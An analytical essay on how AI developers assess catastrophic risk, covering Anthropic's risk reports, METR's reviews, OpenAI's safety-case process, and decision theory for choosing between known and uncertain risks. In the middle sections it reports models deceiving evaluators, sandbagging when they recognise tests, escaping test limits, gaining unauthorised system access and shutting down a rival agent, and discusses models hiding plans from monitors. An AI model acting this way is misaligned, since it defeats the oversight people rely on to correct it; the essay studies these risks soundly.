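Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment would appear only on particular ones. The list contains eight routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of future models or copying itself to outside computers. Each of the first three terms is a product:

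chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm

The report's numbered claims supply most of the ratings.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because people have observed it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
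| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm (claim 4) | See left | Low (claim 5) |

This is an improvement on February, because a critic can now challenge each cell separately. But the formula requires multiplication, and Anthropic states the claims in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", without percentages. On the climate panel's scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%. If we take 10% for that factor and assume that harm "somewhat likely" to be mitigated still occurs half the time, the two rated factors in the second row multiply to 5%. Someone who reads them as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5 gets 0.02%, which is 250 times lower. The harm itself has no rating, so a cautious reader has to assume it would be catastrophic.

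Verbal ratings can also mislead when an argument chains several together. Part of claim 5 rests on four steps: a misaligned model would try more than once, some of its attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would detect at least one of them, and it would then prevent the harm. Anthropic considers each step likely given the one before. If "likely" means 80%, the probability that all four hold is only 41%. For the whole chain to reach 80%, each step would need a probability of about 95%.

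Claims 7 and 8 cover the remaining terms. Claim 7 is that the list of routes is sufficient. Anthropic's argument for it is essentially that its staff thought hard about how misalignment could do harm and these were the possibilities they found. For claim 8, on engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that few people would want to build a catastrophic model and that it would be hard to do so unnoticed. Neither claim is based on a failure count, and claim 7 could hardly be, because people can't count routes they haven't thought of.

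### Whether Anthropic would have noticed

Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, which is not in the table. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for the model Mythos Preview, had already examined some of the skills involved: reasoning that people cannot read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

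The argument against hidden, pervasive misalignment rests on four points. Earlier models showed no sign of it. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be misaligned, their behaviour was easy to spot. Normal training seemed unlikely to produce misalignment that never showed during training. The alignment assessment also gave misalignment many chances to appear. Each point relies on misalignment not having been seen, so it is only as strong as the chance that someone would have seen it if it were there.

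The four checks provide much weaker evidence together than they would if they had nothing in common. In an invented example, the initial chance of severe hidden misalignment is 10%, and each check would miss it half the time. If the checks fail independently, all four miss it 1 time in 16, and a clean result lowers the 10% to about 0.7%. If there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model could evade every check, the same clean result leaves 1.7%. If that chance is 50%, it leaves 5.6%. Even with a 10% chance of total evasion, adding more checks of the same kind can never bring the figure below 1.1%.

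The first limitation Anthropic lists in the section is the possibility of stronger covert capabilities. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Kumari explains in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that a model could underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, for instance to improve its chances of being released. Anthropic is working to make its tests more realistic but admits that its measures of test recognition are imperfect.

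A month later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provided some counts of incidents that Anthropic had noticed or missed. It describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases in July but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic discovered that set in August while gathering material for METR, the research organisation that reviews its reports. The fourth case dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not know about it when it rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 in February.

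Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known cases again and no others as serious. With four out of four found, the exact 95% lower limit on the detection rate is 47%. Even that is too optimistic, because the four cases are hardly independent trials: all arose in tests built by one outside partner. The search also looked for internet access, which leaves traces, whereas claim 1 concerns models that try to leave none.

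The report's section on weapons provides a second example. In February Anthropic listed filters against requests for help with biological weapons among the main protections behind its "very low but not negligible" rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from the contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap and retroactively revised its rating to no higher than "low". The published rating had therefore rested on a false assumption about the company's own systems, the kind of error that Ord and colleagues wanted assessors to allow for, although the gap does not show that anyone came closer to a weapon.

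### From "very low" to "low"

The August report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes this to what the models did in tests designed to bring out their worst behaviour. Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed, Mythos 5 shut down a rival. Results from cybersecurity tests also contributed, but Anthropic redacted some details.

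Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so no measurement had crossed a fixed threshold. It had also lost some confidence in a supporting argument, that severe misalignment would be easy to spot, after OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July. It had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI runs in which Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions. Choosing the higher rating was sensible, but another assessor with the same evidence could have left the rating unchanged.

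The two ratings also describe slightly different events. Anthropic's definition of sabotage referred to a higher risk of "catastrophic outcomes" in February and to "significantly harmful outcomes" in August. The August definition is wider, so the probability should be higher even if the models stay the same. With numerical estimates, Anthropic could have shown how much of the change came from each of the models, the definition and its own doubts.

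### From lines of code to catastrophic risk

The section on automated research and development (R&D) deals with AI that speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or, if the AI has dangerous goals, leads to catastrophe directly. The argument includes a count, and Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives the next steps. In outline:

1. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software.
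2. AI assistance makes Anthropic's research significantly faster.
3. The research is not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.
4. The models have therefore not reached the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.
5. The catastrophic risk is low.

Only the first step is a count, and it says little about speed. If coding takes up a share f of research time and AI makes it k times faster, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

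1 / (1 − f + f/k)

With f = 40% and k = 5, the factor is 1.47. Even if AI reduced coding time to zero, research would double in speed only if coding had previously taken half the time. Neither f nor k can be calculated from the share of code that Claude writes, and some of that code may be work that nobody would have done by hand. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence for the third step, and ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models scored too near the top to be told apart.

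METR investigated the same question with much more access than outsiders normally get. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) The finding is somewhat more credible because METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

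Anthropic's threshold of two is near the middle of METR's interval, so METR's estimate neither supports nor rules out Anthropic's view that the pace had not doubled. The two figures also measure different things. METR's comparison period already included some help from AI, so the increase over a world without AI could be larger. The factor of two, however, includes every cause of acceleration. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, AI alone gives a factor of 1.6. This evidence is too loose to show that a model is above or below the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether the developer or the critic has the burden of proof.

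In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. The low rating held despite serious doubt about one of the steps leading to it, so it never depended much on that step. It rests on a judgement about how faster research leads to disaster, and the count of code contributes almost nothing to that judgement.

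The rating's history is unclear. ai.rud.is says it stayed at "low", with less conviction than before, but the summary table from February gave "very low". Anthropic may have revised the rating in between, since METR had criticized the February argument.

### What METR was able to check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the pilot, on terms that changed between reviews. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic (2025) had removed passages that were commercially sensitive or might help people misuse models, and it asked METR and an internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that report's evidence generally clearly represented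 but wanted more analysis in places.

METR was much more critical of the automated-R&D section in the February report, which took up about five pages, compared with some 45 for sabotage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, so a lack of access does not easily explain the verdict. METR (2026) published the original and updated reviews together in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. The finding concerned the argument, so the risk could still be very low, but readers would have only Anthropic's word for that.

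In October METR reviewed the August report's misalignment section, which contains the eight claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working only from the report can check whether its claims follow from the evidence it describes, but not whether that description is accurate or complete. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up METR's position under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

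Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their text. The veto still matters, because outsiders might never learn of an unfavourable review that a company had blocked.

The November review had better terms. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. According to thezvi, the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers learn that an independent reviewer saw the evidence, which is valuable, but they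 cannot follow the reasoning themselves.

METR's reviews uncovered more when it had greater access to the data. With high access, METR questioned whether the models were really below the threshold, and Anthropic found the fourth hacking incident while collecting transcripts for METR. These are only two instances, but they suggest that a favourable review based on the report alone should add little confidence.

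### OpenAI's guidelines

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", arguing that each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

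OpenAI's training safety guidelines are mainly about who must be convinced by a safety case. As 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, one team writes the case, and someone from outside that team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

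The dissent report directly addresses the one-sidedness that Barrett and colleagues described, in which the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. It also provides a second judgement of the same risk, and the gap between the two would give readers a rough idea of how uncertain both are. However, the dissenter works for the same company and may share the author's assumptions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Under the guidelines, developers should take some measurements, such as how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels that block further progress, though someone still has to decide what those levels should be.

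By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a working process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. OpenAI reviews a model's safety before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of the model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes, which isolate the model from outside systems. It relies more on alignment later.

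OpenAI calls this defence in depth, meaning that if one layer fails, others should prevent or limit the harm. As with the 27 programs that failed on the same inputs, the benefit depends on whether the layers fail separately. A model capable enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at hiding its plans from a monitor. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, which tests that layer against the kind of model it has to contain. But if today's models fail to escape, that is only weak evidence that the next, more capable one will fail too. The company has acted on its judgements by pausing training and holding back the model GPT-6.1 Astra, at a cost to itself.

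Google DeepMind's published plans, as of 2025, also rely on procedure. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal safety councils review the response plan. This commits the company to a process but doesn't provide an estimate to compare with Anthropic's.

### A measured trigger for a judged argument

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed using a measurement to decide when a developer must make its case. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The levels would be based on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

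perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p_i)

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N of them. Better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely options.

A developer can calculate perplexity very precisely, because a test text supplies millions of predictions. But perplexity measures capability, and no known formula turns it into a probability of harm. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make a model far more capable without changing how well it predicts text. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so nobody outside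 can verify them. Even if everyone agreed on the measurement, the safety case a developer then had to make would rest on judgement.

### Criticism from assurance engineers, and the developers' defence

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, the profession that reviews safety cases, criticised AI researchers' use of them in a paper for the IASEAI 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Anthropic does not claim that its reports are safety cases in the strict sense, and they fall short in two respects. First, they cover the company's activities as a whole, so no single system has to pass in a single setting. Second, Anthropic rates the risk as "low", which does not establish that it is acceptable. An engineer for a nuclear plant argues that the plant meets a required limit, whereas Anthropic rates the risk and then decides for itself that the benefits justify it.

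The developers' best defence is that nobody can yet provide the missing rigour. An aircraft engineer can reuse evidence from earlier aircraft because new ones resemble them, while a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Anthropic described the threat from novel weapons as "inherently uncertain" and did not claim that its February report was comprehensive. A percentage for such a risk could give readers false confidence, and a developer that had to publish a full safety case or nothing might publish nothing. Because Anthropic published its incomplete arguments, METR could reject one of them, and it could tell without a numerical estimate that the February section failed to support its conclusion.

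This is a good reason to publish incomplete arguments, but a weaker reason to leave out numbers. Critics can use Anthropic's list of limitations to decide what to examine, but nobody can tell from the word "low" how much Anthropic allowed for those limitations. Anthropic also wrote the risk as a sum of products, which requires quantities of some kind, even if only wide ranges.

Anthropic has been stricter about measurements. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports that in November 2026 the company recommended checking AI graders against human experts, stating the statistical uncertainty, and documenting each test so that others can repeat it. "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it," the company wrote. These recommendations would improve the test scores that go into a risk report, but they don't cover the steps that decide the rating,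 such as the judgement that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work against a model with hidden goals. When Anthropic did put a number on a judgement, saying that its research was not yet twice as fast, METR could compare the claim with its own estimate and dispute it within three months.

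## How should one choose between a known risk and an uncertain one?

The choice is often between a new system and an older one whose risks are better known. Suppose a regulator can license one of two systems, A or B, which bring the same benefits and do the same harm each time they fail. A has a long record and fails once in 1,000 demands. B is new, and experts give a 90% chance that it fails once in 10,000 demands and a 10% chance that it fails once in 200. So B is probably ten times safer than A, but it may be five times more dangerous.

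### Going by the average

In Savage's theory, a rational person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total. Since A and B differ only in how often they fail, the regulator can simply compare average failure rates. For B this is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00059

B's average is lower than A's 0.001, so the regulator licenses B. The choice would change only if the probability of the high rate rose above 18.4%, where the averages are equal. It makes no difference that A's figure comes from a record and B's from a panel.

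A follower of Savage can still have a good reason to choose A. Over a million demands, A would fail about 1,000 times, while B would fail about 100 times or about 5,000 times. If emergency services can cope with 1,000 failures but not 5,000, the harm per failure is not constant, so average failure rates are the wrong basis for comparison. A regulator should check for this before applying any other rule, because much of what looks like dislike of an uncertain probability may be an ordinary wish to avoid very large losses.

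### Preparing for the worst

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), replaced the single probability distribution with a set of them, C. The value of an option f is its expected utility under the least favourable member of the set:

V(f) = minimum over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

If C includes both experts' rates, the regulator has to treat B as failing at 0.005 and so chooses A. Theorists call this the maxmin rule.

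Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had derived his. Under one of these, uncertainty aversion, hedging between two equally attractive gambles never makes a person worse off. For example, someone who doesn't know the mix of red and black balls in an urn can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, and then has an even chance of winning whatever the mix.

The choice under this rule depends almost entirely on what C contains. If C contains both rates, the experts' 90% has no effect, and the regulator would choose A even if the experts were 99.9% sure of the low rate. If C contained every conceivable rate, the regulator would have to treat any new system as if it always failed. A narrower C can lead the regulator to choose B. For example, if the experts agree only that the probability of the high rate is between 5% and 15%, B's worst average is 0.15 × 0.005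 + 0.85 × 0.0001, or about 0.0008, which is low enough for the regulator to choose B.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With a weight of α on the worst, B counts as

0.005α + 0.0001(1 − α)

The regulator switches to A once α passes 0.184. This matches the 18.4% at which B's average failure rate equals A's, because the arithmetic is the same. But the 18.4% was a probability, which evidence about B could change, while α measures the regulator's pessimism, to which evidence about B is irrelevant.

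Ellsberg proposed a similar rule in 1961. It combines the worst case with the best estimate, rather than with the best case, and the weights depend on how much the person trusts the estimate. With an estimate of 0.00059, the regulator chooses A once the weight on the worst case exceeds 9.3%.

### Penalising the spread

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, kept the probabilities that maxmin ignores. The value of an option in their model is

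V(f) = sum over π of μ(π) × φ(E_π[u(f)])

Each π is a possible probability distribution, here one for each failure rate, and μ(π) is the probability the person assigns to π being the right one. φ transforms the expected utility under each π before the averaging. If φ is a straight line, the result is the same as Savage's. If φ curves so that bad results count disproportionately, the person is averse to ambiguity.

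A simple version for failure rates is to square them, average the squares and take the square root:

√(0.9 × 0.0001² + 0.1 × 0.005²) ≈ 0.0016

Under this version, the regulator treats B as equivalent to a system with a measured rate of 0.0016, and chooses A. The penalty can also use a power other than 2. With a power of 1.4 the two systems are almost level, and with a power of 10 B's equivalent rate is 0.004. As the power grows without limit, that rate approaches 0.005. This is in line with the finding of Klibanoff and colleagues that maxmin is the limiting case of their model under infinite ambiguity aversion.

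The model separates what people believe from how they feel about being unsure. The experts supply the probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the regulator supplies the exponent. To find that exponent, one can ask the regulator what measured failure rate would be just as bad as an even chance that the rate is 0 or 0.002. A regulator who answers 0.001 has no aversion to ambiguity, while an answer of 0.0014 corresponds to an exponent of 2. The model's inventors defend this kind of calibration in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, their reply to Larry Epstein's 2010 objections.

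The drawback is that someone has to give a probability for every candidate rate, which Savage's critics say experts often can't do. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the model a new foundation and studies the special case in which people believe that data could reveal the true probabilities. B fits that case, since enough trials would show which rate is right, but the yearly risk of an unprecedented cyber disaster does not, because nobody can repeat the year.

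### Letting the stakes set the caution

A person following maxmin uses the same set of probabilities whether betting $1 or $1 billion. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, finds this too cautious for small decisions. He proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a person should have in a belief before relying on it.

To apply this, the experts give a series of nested ranges instead of a single one. They can hold a precise figure only with low confidence, and they become more confident as the range widens. The regulator then picks the range that suits the stakes and applies maxmin within it. For B, the ranges might look like this:

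| Stakes | Probability that B has the high rate | B's worst average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.0006 | B |
| Moderate | 5% to 15% | 0.0008 | B |
| High | 1% to 40% | 0.0021 | A |

A town could therefore choose B to run its parking meters and A to dispatch its ambulances without changing its mind about B. Each choice depends on whether the town is confident enough, given what is at stake, that the probability of the high rate is below 18.4%.

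The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already reports how confident it is in the likelihoods it gives. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) opens with the panel's findings on how much the climate will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. The panel considers it virtually certain, with high confidence, that warming would exceed 1.5°C, and very likely, but with only medium confidence, that it would stay below 5°C. Under Hill's rule, a government could assume less than 5°C of warming when planning a car park, but perhaps not when planning a sea wall to protect a city.

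A traditional defence of Savage's theory is that people whose bets don't follow a single probability will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hill replies that this assumes people must offer the same odds at all stakes. His example is an urn with 100 balls, at least 10 of them black. A cautious person might pay no more than $100,000 for a ticket worth $1 million if the next ball is black, yet pay much more than 10 cents for a ticket worth $1. These choices don't by themselves guarantee a loss.

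Hill's rule leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever applies it. The theory doesn't specify whether high stakes call for a range up to 40% or only up to 15%, and the choice between A and B depends on which range is used. A developer who wanted approval for B would have a strong incentive to argue that the stakes were only moderate.

### After 1,000 clean trials

Suppose B passes 1,000 trials without a failure. A system with the low rate would do this 90.5% of the time, and one with the high rate 0.67% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that B has the high rate falls from 10% to 0.08%.

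| Rule | B's rate before the test | Choice | B's rate after the test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.00059 | B | 0.0001 | B |
| Squared penalty | 0.0016 | A | 0.0002 | B |
| 30% weight on the worst case | 0.0016 | A | 0.0016 | A |
| Maxmin over both rates | 0.005 | A | 0.005 | A |

With the squared penalty, 202 clean trials would have changed the regulator's choice, but with maxmin even a million would not if the regulator keeps both rates in the set. Updating by Bayes' theorem doesn't change this, because a distribution that is certain of the high rate remains certain of it after any number of successes. The weighted rule in the table has the same problem.

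The regulator can avoid this by dropping hypotheses that fit the data badly. The most drastic method, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the hypotheses under which the result was most probable. But a single successful trial would then eliminate the high rate, because a success has a probability of 0.9999 under the low rate and 0.995 under the high one.

*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) offers a method in between. The assessor moves the whole set part of the way towards the hypotheses that fit best, then applies Bayes' theorem to the new set. Suppose the regulator moves it a tenth of the way. The highest probability that B has the high rate is then 90% instead of 100%, and the 1,000 clean trials reduce it to 6%. B's worst average is now about 0.0004, so the regulator chooses B. Even a small move towards the best-fitting hypotheses therefore lets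 the test results affect the choice.

Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, suggests giving up only the beliefs one holds with less confidence. The two extremes, keeping every hypothesis and keeping only the best-fitting ones, are special cases of his rule.

Heyen (2014) shows that under one well-known learning rule that discards hypotheses, even a cautious person can end up preferring a bet on an urn with an unknown mix of colours to the same bet on an urn with a known mix. People may also learn less than the theories predict. In the standard models, ambiguity disappears as data accumulate, but *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* cites experiments in which people kept making choices that break Savage's axioms.

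### What a staged release is worth

A test is worth something only if a possible result would change the decision. This can be true even for a regulator who already prefers B. Suppose the regulator lets B handle the first 1,000 of a million real demands, and switches to A if B fails twice or more. (After one failure, B's average would still be only 0.0003.)

| Plan for a million demands | Expected failures if B has the low rate | Expected failures if B has the high rate | Average |
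|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B throughout | 100 | 5,000 | 590 |
| B in stages | 104 | 1,160 | 210 |

The staged release cuts the average number of failures from 590 to 210. If B has the high rate, it will probably fail about five times in the first stage, and the regulator will withdraw it before it can do much harm. Such a system has a 4% chance of failing at most once and staying in service, and this possibility accounts for most of the 160 failures above A's 1,000.

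With the squared penalty, the staged plan counts as about 380 failures, compared with 1,000 for A. So a regulator too averse to ambiguity to release B everywhere at once can still have good reason to release it in stages.

Maxmin over both rates still favours A, because 1,160 is more than 1,000. A longer first stage would not change this. If B has the high rate, every demand it handles adds expected failures, so no plan that uses B can beat A in the worst case. Someone who followed this rule strictly would never try a new system that might be worse than the old one, which is a strong reason not to put every imaginable failure rate in the set.

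The benefit of staging also depends on three features of the example: failures show up quickly, each one is tolerable, and the first 1,000 demands resemble the rest. If one failure would be a catastrophe, the trials have to take place where a failure can do no harm. If attackers need months to find a weakness, or an AI model behaves better when it recognises a test, a first stage without failures is much weaker evidence than in the calculation.

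### Is it rational to avoid ambiguity?

Ellsberg's best evidence that preferring the known risk can be rational was that some decision theorists stood by this choice after reflection. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that rational beliefs need support from data and reasoning, and that without it any precise probability is arbitrary. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, so someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can keep that belief for life and still satisfy them.

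Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Its experts disagree about the probability. If the government would attack at 90% but not at 20%, they argue, it can't rationally act as if it knew 90% to be right. It could fall back on a default, such as peace, or use a cautious rule such as maxmin. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, because defaults encourage a bias towards the status quo and maxmin breaks the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's most appealing axioms. The principle says that if two options give the same result in some event, that event should not affect the choice between them.

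The argument applies to B if the experts' 10% is arbitrary. If they had said 25%, B's average would have been 0.0013 and a follower of Savage would have chosen A. The argument is much weaker if the experts can explain why 25% is too high.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that the choices Ellsberg described are mistakes, and that people would see this if they followed the consequences over time. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), a draft of the same paper, they use an urn with 120 balls, 40 of them black and the rest an unknown mix of red and yellow. For a $100 prize, a person who follows maxmin would rather bet on "red or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance of winning, than on "black or yellow", which might have only a one-third chance.

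Suppose she wins if the ball is yellow, and otherwise is told that it isn't and chooses between red and black. She plans to choose red. But once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, black has at least a one-third chance and red may have none, so she switches to black. This leaves her with "black or yellow", the bet she liked less. If she foresees the switch, she would pay up to $33 to choose without the information. If she doesn't, she might pay a fee for the chance to choose red, then switch to a bet she could have had for free.

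Al-Najjar and Weinstein also find a problem with her resolving to stick to her plan. Suppose she can pay $30 beforehand to make yellow a winning colour. Her best plan is to bet on red if she pays and on black if she doesn't. When the ball turns out not to be yellow, the two situations differ only in whether she has already spent the $30, which shouldn't affect her bet.

The regulator can face the same difficulty. Suppose he follows maxmin, and someone offers him a free test of B with 1,000 harmless trials. He knows that a clean result would persuade him to discard the high rate and license B, but he also sees a small chance that a bad system will pass. Taking the test would therefore raise his worst-case failure rate from 0.001 to 0.00103, so he prefers to decline it. Few members of the public would accept that as a reason not to test a safety system.

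In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that people who turn down information in such cases do so because they fear it will lead them to abandon a plan they now think best, not because they dislike information itself. If they could bind themselves to the plan, more information could never make them worse off. In his view, a theory can have only two of three attractive features: room for every attitude to ambiguity, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and plans that people go on to carry out. Savage's theory keeps the last two. Siniscalchi thinks a person may reasonably give up one of those instead, provided she still stands by her choices after reflection. He agrees with the critics that it is irrational to fail to foresee one's own change of mind and end up with a worse bet.

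This reply shows that aversion to ambiguity can be coherent, but it gives someone who decides on behalf of others little reason to adopt it. A regulator can avoid some of the trouble by making a commitment before the test, for example by announcing how many failures it will allow B. It should consider the average as well as the worst case when choosing that number, because if it considers only the worst case, the safest commitment will again be to ignore the test.

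Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people might make Ellsberg's choices by mistake. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may know more about it or have rigged it, so people sensibly avoid bets with unknown odds. They carry this habit into experiments where nobody can change the odds. A safety case is more like ordinary life than like the experiment. The developer usually knows more about B than the regulator does and wants B approved, and attackers look for whatever makes it fail. The regulator therefore has reason to distrust a favourable estimate even under Savage's theory, and can allow for this by raising the 10%. If the adjusted figure exceeds 18.4%, the regulator should choose A, without needing a special rule about ambiguity.

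### Uncertainty on both sides

So far the uncertainty about B has counted mainly against it, but a new system can also turn out better than expected. A regulator who allows for unforeseen harms should allow for unforeseen benefits too. In the example, B's failure rate can't be much better than the experts' low rate, because even a perfect B would fail only 0.0001 less often. The benefits B provides when it works may exceed expectations by much more, but the example assumes these are equal for both systems.

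The older option may be uncertain as well. Gilboa and colleagues describe a health official deciding whether to give newborns a vaccine that prevents deaths from a virus but can itself cause some. Withholding the vaccine is the familiar course, but nobody knows the exact risk of death with or without it.

A's rate of 0.001 likewise comes from the demands it has met so far. If attackers have started using new methods that could raise it to 0.006, maxmin selects B, whose worst rate is 0.005. Similarly, a developer who holds back a new AI model may leave people using an older one, whose safeguards attackers have had longer to study.

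The choice also depends on which figures the regulator compares. Suppose that A fails at a rate of 0.001 and B at 0.0001 if the attackers' new methods don't spread, and that A fails at 0.006 and B at 0.005 if they do. B is then safer in both situations, so no degree of caution can justify choosing A. But a regulator who compares A's past record (0.001) with B's worst case (0.005) would choose A, in effect assuming that attackers will use the new methods only on B.

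## How should evaluators present measured and judged risks together?

The regulator did the arithmetic correctly but compared two different things, A's past record and B's worst case. An evaluator can prevent this mistake by showing where each figure came from and what it covers. Some critics would go further and not put numbers on judged risks at all, at least when the harm is as large and new as the worst that people fear from AI.

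### The case against numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because estimates of p(doom), the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, were driving public debate more than ever. They considered the new estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

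They argue by elimination. A forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and the first is to count similar cases. For extinction through AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The second is to derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can model how much rarer larger ones are. Nobody has such a model for technical progress and politics.

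The remaining way to support a judged probability is to point to the forecaster's good record on other questions. Such a record barely reflects errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, telling them apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

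Some people conclude that judged probabilities are guesses, and point to how widely they vary. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the AI specialists' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds during months of discussion, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

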